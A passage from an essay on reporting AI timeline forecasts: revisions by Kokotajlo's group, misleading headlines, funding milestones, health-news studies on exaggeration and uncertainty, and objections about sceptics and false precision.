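Companies still publish forecasts without giving a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how likely Anthropic thinks its own prediction is. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for roughly human-level AI.) Phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, but the company's statements vary. Anthropic could settle the question by stating a single probability.

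When the press gets a forecast wrong, the forecaster should correct it in public, quickly and in detail. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* did this in January 2026, naming the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets. The outlets' main error was comparing two different statistics. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. A reporter who compares the old "most likely year" with a new "50% date" will find a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

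Kokotajlo had in fact moved his 50% date from 2028 to the end of 2030, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly reported that he had "rolled back his timeline". The forecasters also accepted some of the blame for the confusion, because they had not displayed their earlier 50% dates prominently. Kokotajlo's remark to the New York Times about 2027 had added to the confusion.

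### Forecasters who changed their dates in 2026

The January correction also listed Kokotajlo's earlier estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. His estimate was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Few profiled researchers have published such a list.

His group then revised its forecasts three more times in 2026. In April it made its dates earlier, mainly because AI was improving faster than expected at programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates but said the group's original method had "huge weaknesses". In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the dates earlier again.

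| Update | Milestone | Previous forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo: 50% by 2028 (in April 2025) | 50% by December 2030 |
| April | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Kokotajlo: 50% by late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | 50% by mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| August | The same | As in April | Slightly earlier |
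| November | An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | All authors: likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The November update is a good example of how to revise a forecast. The forecasters state a condition along with the date, name the evidence that did most to change their minds, and admit how badly it surprised them. That evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters inferred an AI-driven speed-up from this estimate, and even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to one that large. They also warn that they wrote in a hurry and may have made errors.

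However, the group used three different milestones in one year, which makes its revisions hard to compare. It also wants governments and companies to slow AI down and uses the new dates to argue for that, so reporters should mention its position as readily as they would a founder's shares in a company. The estimates moved later and then earlier within a few months, which is a reason to report them with wide margins of error.

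FutureSearch also changed its view. Its forecasts were the most conservative of those published with "AI 2027", and it had found the scenario "farfetched". A year later it judged many of the predictions "scarily close to our reality" and began updating its own forecasts.

Headlines still reduce such revisions to the earliest date. Croxton (2026) covered the November changes for Defense One in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline keeps the "may" but omits the condition about a slowdown.

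### What funders and officials could do

Funders' review panels should include people who know the subject but have no stake in the proposal, and at least one person who doubts it. Most of the jurors who chose the Human Brain Project were not brain scientists. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose future they predict, and that outsiders test influential models as severely as they test models of the climate or the economy.

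Funders could hold researchers to their early promises by paying them as they reach milestones. A funder could have paid Henry Markram to simulate a rat brain first and released the money for a human brain only when the rat simulation worked. But researchers who write their own milestones will choose easy ones, and if the milestones are fixed, a team can lose funding for following an unexpected discovery. Outside reviewers could set the milestones and revise them every two years or so.

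Officials who decide in advance what evidence would change their plans don't have to rely on anyone's predicted date, or judge whether Hinton or Yann LeCun is the better forecaster. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress if AI becomes able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

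Governments can also check claims about products already on sale. Thais recommends independent audits, but only if the auditors don't assume that the system works. She adds that regulators can already use consumer protection and fraud law against exaggerated claims.

### Is there evidence that careful reporting works?

The best evidence comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases from leading British universities. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration that scientists blame on reporters may therefore start in their own universities.

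In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues later tested a remedy with nine press offices. They randomly chose some of 312 press releases to receive more accurate headlines and claims or an explicit caveat. The offices didn't always follow the plan, so the overall improvement in news headlines was small. But when a press release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. Journalists were no less likely to cover the more careful press releases.

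Stating uncertainty also seems to reduce trust very little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Trust fell slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

None of these studies was about AI or predictions with specific dates, so they support the proposals only by analogy. They do suggest that a laboratory can improve many articles at once by writing an accurate announcement. Evidence for the checklists is weaker. *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints the eighteen pitfalls, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* recommends them. This shows that teachers and researchers value the list, but not that journalists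 who use it write more accurate stories.

### Objections

Caution can lead forecasters and journalists to understate fast progress. Todd reports that in August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI reached 94% by September. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A newspaper that simply gave both men's remarks equal weight would not have helped readers judge who was more likely to be right.

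Thais's own paper has the same problem. In 2024 she called self-driving cars perhaps the most overhyped use of AI and wrote that safe, reliable ones would not arrive soon. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The same rules should apply to sceptics. Anyone who says a machine will not do a job soon should also name the job, the date and the probability.

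Unreleased models are harder to report on because reporters can't test them. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to staff and internal data. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports METR's estimate that scores on the company's internal index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. Reporters can't supply that evidence, but they can tell readers who saw it and what the public version leaves out, which is still better than relying on a chief executive's word.

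Probabilities and dates can also look more exact than they are, and a detailed calculation does not make them reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses an elaborate model that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2053. A 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the date to 2043, and even that now looks late. Going back to words such as "probably" would be no better, but ranges help. Kokotajlo's group, for example, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

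A profile can report forecasts accurately without removing the person from the story. Some editors will object that readers want people and drama, not resolution criteria, and Weiss-Blatt quotes a Guardian journalist who said that an article on AI's worst outcomes had five times as many readers as one on its best. But the rewritten radiology claim takes two sentences, which leaves Rothman plenty of room for the island and the chainsaw. A researcher's mistakes can also make good scenes. Hinton's admission that he had based his idea of radiology on a former student who disliked people reveals as much about him as the dead dragonfly does, and it helps readers judge his next prediction.
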